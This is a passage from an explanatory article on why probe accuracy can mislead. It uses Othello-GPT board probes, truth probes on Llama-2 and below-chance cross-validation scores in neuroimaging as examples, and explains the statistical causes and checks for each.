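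With Li and colleagues' score of 79.6%, the linear colour probe would be about level with Garg's 80% baseline instead of below it. But the two figures come from different sets of games, and the difference between them is too small to interpret. Garg's majority baseline of 46% agrees with the average share of empty squares, which is 46.1% if the board after the sixtieth move is included, although it differs from the 53% in Li and colleagues' footnote.

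None of this undermines the result with relative labels. The linear probe is wrong on 1.4% of squares and the baseline on about 19%, and neither the amount of training data nor the choice of classifier is likely to explain that difference.

### What a low score says about absence

Li and colleagues correctly found that a linear probe can't accurately decode black and white labels from Othello-GPT. This doesn't show that the model has no linear representation of the board, or that it has learned little more about the board than a randomised network. Using different labels or a stronger probe could still uncover information that this probe missed.

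Comparing only linear probe scores can also hide differences between networks. The linear colour probe gets about 73% on a randomised network and 75% on a trained one. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy on the randomised network by about one point, so that network seems to contain little usable information about colour. The trained network contains almost complete information, but a linear probe can't recover it using colour labels.

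When a hidden-layer probe does much better than a linear probe on a trained network but not on a randomised one, as happened with Othello, the trained network probably contains information that the linear probe misses. The gap can't show whether the representation is nonlinear or the labels are unsuitable. Training separate linear probes on different parts of the data can help distinguish these possibilities. In Othello, a single linear probe did poorly, but separate probes for each player's moves were nearly perfect. The method works only if researchers split the data by the right variable, and Nanda found that variable by examining neurons, not probe scores.

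The model's behaviour was another reason to doubt that information was missing. Legal moves depend on the current colours of the discs, and Othello-GPT almost never predicted an illegal one. This isn't conclusive, because Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the model often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe first gets the whole board right. Probe accuracy also drops towards the end of games, even when the labels are "mine" and "yours". They could not tell whether the model has trouble computing the full board at that stage or doesn't need it because simpler rules are enough.

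"Linear" arguably loses its meaning if researchers can change the labels until a linear probe succeeds. Nanda and colleagues illustrate a related difficulty with gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. A neuron whose activity equaled that square would represent squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly, and neither description is obviously the right one. In their view, what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

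The objection is weak here, because the new labels follow from a symmetry of the game and researchers also used them to control the model's predictions precisely. It would matter more if researchers tried dozens of labellings and reported the best, and they would then need to correct for the search, just as they would after trying many layers.

### Shared structure behind a similarity of 0.03

Comparisons between probes can produce the same kind of false negative. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on mixtures of two Othello-like games. In one mixture, the second game, Iago, had the same rules as Othello but scrambled square names. They trained separate linear probes for the two games on the same model, using the labels mine, yours and empty, and asked whether the model represented both boards the same way.

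The average cosine similarity between matching probe directions was about 0.03, the same as for shuffled probes. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the model had learned two unrelated representations.

Chawla and colleagues then looked for the single rotation in each layer that best aligned one set of directions with the other. After the rotation, the similarity was 0.98. The directions within each set were arranged in almost the same way relative to one another, but the two sets were oriented differently.

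The new score needs a new baseline, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom to line up even unrelated directions. When Chawla and colleagues applied the same procedure to shuffled probes, the similarity rose from 0.03 to 0.68. The score of 0.98 should therefore be compared with 0.68. The difference is still large, but much smaller than the difference from the original baseline of 0.03.

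They also tested a rotation on the model's activity itself. They estimated one rotation for all layers from pairs of matching games. They then gave the model new games of ordinary Othello, rotated its activity at one layer, and checked whether it predicted the corresponding moves in Iago. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is uniform guessing. The model scored close to 1 when they applied the rotation at any layer except the last, and −2.9 without it.

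## Truth probes that score below chance

Othello-GPT records the board almost perfectly, but a linear probe for disc colours trained only on black's moves would get most colours wrong on white's moves, because the directions for black and white swap. Researchers have found similar below-chance scores with probes that classify statements as true or false. A score far below chance can mean that the network's activity encodes the answer with the labels reversed, or that something is wrong with the test.

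### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether language models represent truth in the same way regardless of a statement's topic. They used templates to generate sets of statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" or "x is larger than y", with x and y between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Other sets negated these statements with "not". About half the statements in each set were true, so uniform chance and the majority baseline were both about 50%.

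The researchers recorded the activations of Llama-2 models at the end of each statement, then trained probes on some sets of statements and tested them on others. One of these probes, the mass-mean probe, needs no optimisation. Its direction θ is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. After the activations are shifted to have a mean of zero, the probe classifies a statement with activation x as true if θ·x is positive.

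Garg trained text-only classifiers on the same sets and compared them with the published mass-mean probes:

| Trained on | Tested on | Text alone | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |

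In the last two rows, the wording learned from the training sets is useless on the test set, but the probes are almost always right. The probes in the third row could be detecting likely text rather than truth, because Llama-2-70B gives true translations a much higher probability than false ones (a correlation of 0.95). Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text with likely and unlikely endings, and those probes were also accurate on the translations.

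The negated translations are better evidence. The model tends to assign higher probability to the false ones, with a correlation of −0.89 between truth and log probability, so a probe for likely text should score below 50% on them. Scores of 96% and 99% are hard to explain unless the probes detect something close to truth, although Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that it could be a related property, such as being commonly believed.

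### A cue that reverses

The "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets each cover all 1,980 ordered pairs of 45 numbers. A text classifier can learn that "x is larger than y" is usually true when x starts with "ninety", and it gets 99% of new "larger than" statements right. But every pair that makes a true "larger than" statement makes a false "smaller than" statement, so the same rule gives the wrong answer on "smaller than" for every pair it classified correctly on "larger than".

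The 13B model's probe probably fails for a similar reason. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements in the two sets separated along opposite directions in this model, but along a shared direction in the 70B model. They suggested that a probe can pick up a mixture of truth and another feature whose relation to truth changes between datasets.

A simple model shows when the other feature wins. Let T be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let C be 1 if the first number is larger and −1 if it isn't. Suppose that the activity is Ta + Cb, where a and b are the directions for truth and for number order. In the "larger than" set, C equals T, so the average activity is a + b for true statements and −(a + b) for false ones. The probe's direction is therefore θ = 2(a + b). In the "smaller than" set, C equals −T, the activity is T(a − b), and the probe computes:

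θ·x = 2T(a + b)·(a − b) = 2T(|a|² − |b|²)

The probe is always right if a is longer than b. If b is longer, the probe is always wrong and scores 0%, even if the direction a alone would separate true from false perfectly. If the two lengths are about equal, noise determines the answers and accuracy is close to 50%. The 70B model's 55% may therefore come from two strong features that nearly cancel rather than from a weak truth feature.

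Training on both sets removes the cue, because the average of 2(a + b) and 2(a − b) is 2a, which contains only the truth component. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes trained on statements and their opposites generalise better to other sets.

For the cities, the misleading feature may be the association between a city and a country, since "Paris" is associated with "France" whether or not the sentence contains "not". In the 13B model, the directions separating true from false for cities and for negated cities are opposite in early layers, at right angles in later ones and finally aligned. The simple model gives the same sequence if b is first longer than a, then equal in length, then shorter. Accuracy on this transfer therefore depends on the layer as well as the model.

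The layer may be one reason the 70B model scores only 37% on negated cities, compared with 75% for the smaller model. Even so, this result does not fit well with Marks and Tegmark's conclusion that larger models represent truth more generally. The text classifier scored 35% because it memorised city-country pairs during training, and the negated set repeats every pair with the opposite label. A linear text classifier that memorised less scored 47%.

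Garg doesn't calculate normalised scores for the first two rows, because the scores would be meaningless. With a text baseline of 0%, the 13B probe's 7% accuracy would give a normalised score of 7%, but a coin toss would get 50%.

A direction that fails this badly on one set can still affect the model's judgements on another. Marks and Tegmark added the 13B probe's "larger than" direction to the model's activations for false Spanish translations, which moved its answers 71% of the way to those for true ones. Subtracting the direction from the activations for true translations moved the answers 79% of the way to those for false ones. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on the translations but reduced these effects to 26% and 53%. The simple model doesn't predict that drop, which also surprised Marks and Tegmark.

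A language model may learn a truth direction because it helps predict later words. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The model quickly memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict later words. If large models learn in the same order, they would learn associations such as Paris and France before a general truth direction.

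### Test sets that depend on the training set

A probe can also score below chance when the activity contains no information. When classes are equally common, blind guessing is right 1/n of the time only if the test labels are independent of what the probe learned in training. Cross-validation can violate this condition.

Suppose there are n classes with 50 examples each, and researchers hold out one example at a time. The training set then has 49 examples of the held-out example's class and 50 of every other class. A classifier that has learned only the class frequencies predicts one of the most common classes, which is never the right one, so its accuracy is 0% rather than 1/n. The nearest-neighbour classifier's 2.1% accuracy on the forty image classes may be a weaker form of the same effect.

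Holding out the same number of examples from every class keeps the frequencies equal, but the class averages can cause the same problem. Let D be the difference between the average activity of two classes in the whole dataset, and let f be the share of examples held out. Then:

D = (1 − f) × D_train + f × D_test

If D is zero, D_train and D_test have opposite signs unless both are zero. The class with the higher average in training would then have the lower average in the test set, in every fold, so the order a probe learned would be reversed. Jamalabadi and colleagues identified this dependence as a cause of scores below chance and noted that it doesn't average out across folds. A blog post about their work illustrates it with two barely different classes of 12 examples each. In one of three folds, the class averages were in opposite orders in the training and test sets, and a classifier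 got only one of eight test examples right.

The effect matters most when the sample and the true difference between the classes are both small. Accuracy on pure noise can still average 50%. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, simulated 500 noise datasets, each with 100 examples and 200 features. The expected accuracy was 50%, but individual datasets tended to score lower when their features happened to be less correlated with the labels than is typical of noise, and accidental correlations pushed others above 50%.

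Some methods of removing a confound make the correlations between features and labels artificially small. Snoek and colleagues tried to predict people's gender from brain scans without relying on brain size, which predicted gender well on its own. They estimated how each feature of the scans varied with brain size across the whole dataset, subtracted that variation, and then cross-validated. Accuracy fell significantly below chance in all analyses of one type of scan data and some analyses of the other.

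In simulated noise, the same procedure lowered accuracy to 0% when the confound matched the label perfectly and there were 1,000 features. Subtracting such a confound makes D zero for every feature, so each one points to the wrong class in the test set. When Snoek and colleagues instead estimated the correction separately within each fold, accuracy on noise returned to 50%, and accuracy on the brain scans was above chance again. Leaving people out until men and women had similar brain sizes inflated accuracy, because it tended to remove people who were hard to classify.

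### A balanced set of cities

Carefully balanced datasets for language models have the same weakness. Researchers were testing whether models linearly represent XORs, features that are true when exactly one of two other features is true. For comparison, they probed a Llama-2-13B network with shuffled weights, using statements about cities and their negations. Some probes scored below 50% on held-out statements.

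The likely explanation is overfitting to individual words. Suppose that ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and that two of them go into the test set at random. If both test statements are false, the training set has five true statements and three false ones. A probe that learns to call statements about India true then gets both test statements wrong. The same happens in reverse if both are true. If one is true and the other false, the training set is balanced and the probe can only guess. The expected accuracy is:

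(20/45) × 0% + (25/45) × 50% = 28%

The original city set has an even stricter balance, with one true and one false statement for each city. With a random split, a test statement's counterpart is usually in the training set and always has the opposite label. Garg's text classifiers scored 46% on cities and 45% on negated cities when trained and tested within each set. A mild form of this effect would produce such scores, but 50% is within or at the edge of both confidence intervals.

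Scores far below 50% disappeared in a larger experiment with 10,000 random pieces of text. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment also used different features.

### Zero per cent with complete information

With two classes, a reliably wrong probe is as informative as a reliably right one, since reversing its answers turns 7% accuracy into 93%. With more classes, probes that score 0% can differ greatly in how informative they are. Suppose a probe always answers RIGHT for UP, DOWN for RIGHT, LEFT for DOWN and UP for LEFT. It is never correct, but anyone who knows the pattern can recover the true direction every time. If the four directions are equally common, the mutual information between its answers and the true directions is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, the same as for a perfect probe. Numbering the classes differently in the training and test files could produce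 this result.

A probe that never picks the right class but picks evenly among the others provides much less information. Each answer rules out one class. With n equally common classes, this gives log₂(n/(n − 1)) bits, which is 1 bit for two classes, 0.42 bits for four and 0.04 bits for forty. A score of zero therefore guarantees complete information only when there are two classes.

### Finding the cause

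Testing the trained probe on newly collected examples is the clearest way to tell a reversed cue from a faulty split:

| Check | Reversed cue | Dependence between training and test data |
|---|---|---|
| New examples like the training set | Well above 1/n | About 1/n |
| New examples like the original test set | Still below 1/n | About 1/n |
| Wrong answers, with three or more classes | Often the same wrong class for a given true class | Depend on which examples were held out |

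The right-hand column assumes that the activity contains no information about the classes. Splitting the same dataset again at random doesn't count as collecting new examples, because the balance that caused the dependence is still there. Reversing the answers of a two-class probe would turn 0% into 100% on the original folds, but its accuracy on new examples would still be 50%.

A grouped split can remove the dependence by putting all statements about a city, or all recordings from a person, on the same side of the split. The probe then can't apply what it memorised about a city to that city's other statement. But holding out whole groups can create a reversed cue. Slides from NIMH describe an experiment in which condition A comes before condition B in half of the runs and after it in the other half. With four runs, holding out one leaves two with the opposite order and one with the same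 order. A classifier that responds only to order effects, such as fatigue, will learn the opposite of what it needs for the held-out run. Holding out one run of each order at a time would keep the training set balanced.

Permutation tests with the same folds can reveal a faulty split, but only if the shuffle preserves the balance that caused the fault. A frequency-only classifier tested on one example at a time scores 0% with shuffled labels too, since shuffling doesn't change the class sizes. In the India example, shuffling labels across all countries would break the balance of five true and five false, and the shuffled scores would centre on 50%. Shuffling only within each country's statements would preserve that balance and give a baseline of about 28%.

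The wrong shuffle can therefore make a faulty split look like a real effect. In a comment on the blog post about Jamalabadi and colleagues' paper, a researcher reported about 30% accuracy when using neural recordings to distinguish two sounds, but 50% with shuffled labels. The person who replied suggested looking for mislabelled data and checking that both sounds were equally common in every fold.

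Groups can also raise accuracy when the classes don't really differ. In *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) studied this in data where each class consists of smaller groups, such as several recordings from each person. They address it by shuffling the labels of whole groups, as with the four trials of each fNIRS question.

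Many researchers would never reach these checks, because they test only whether accuracy is above chance. The 13B probe classified about 139 of 1,980 "smaller than" statements correctly. Random guessing would almost certainly do at least as well, so a one-sided test gives a p-value of almost 1 and the probe appears to have decoded nothing. A two-sided test would detect the difference from chance, since 7% is about 38 standard errors below 50% if the statements are independent.

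With many classes, even a two-sided test needs a large sample to detect a score below chance. Random guessing among forty classes gets all 100 examples wrong about 8% of the time, so even a score of zero on a test set of that size would not be significant.
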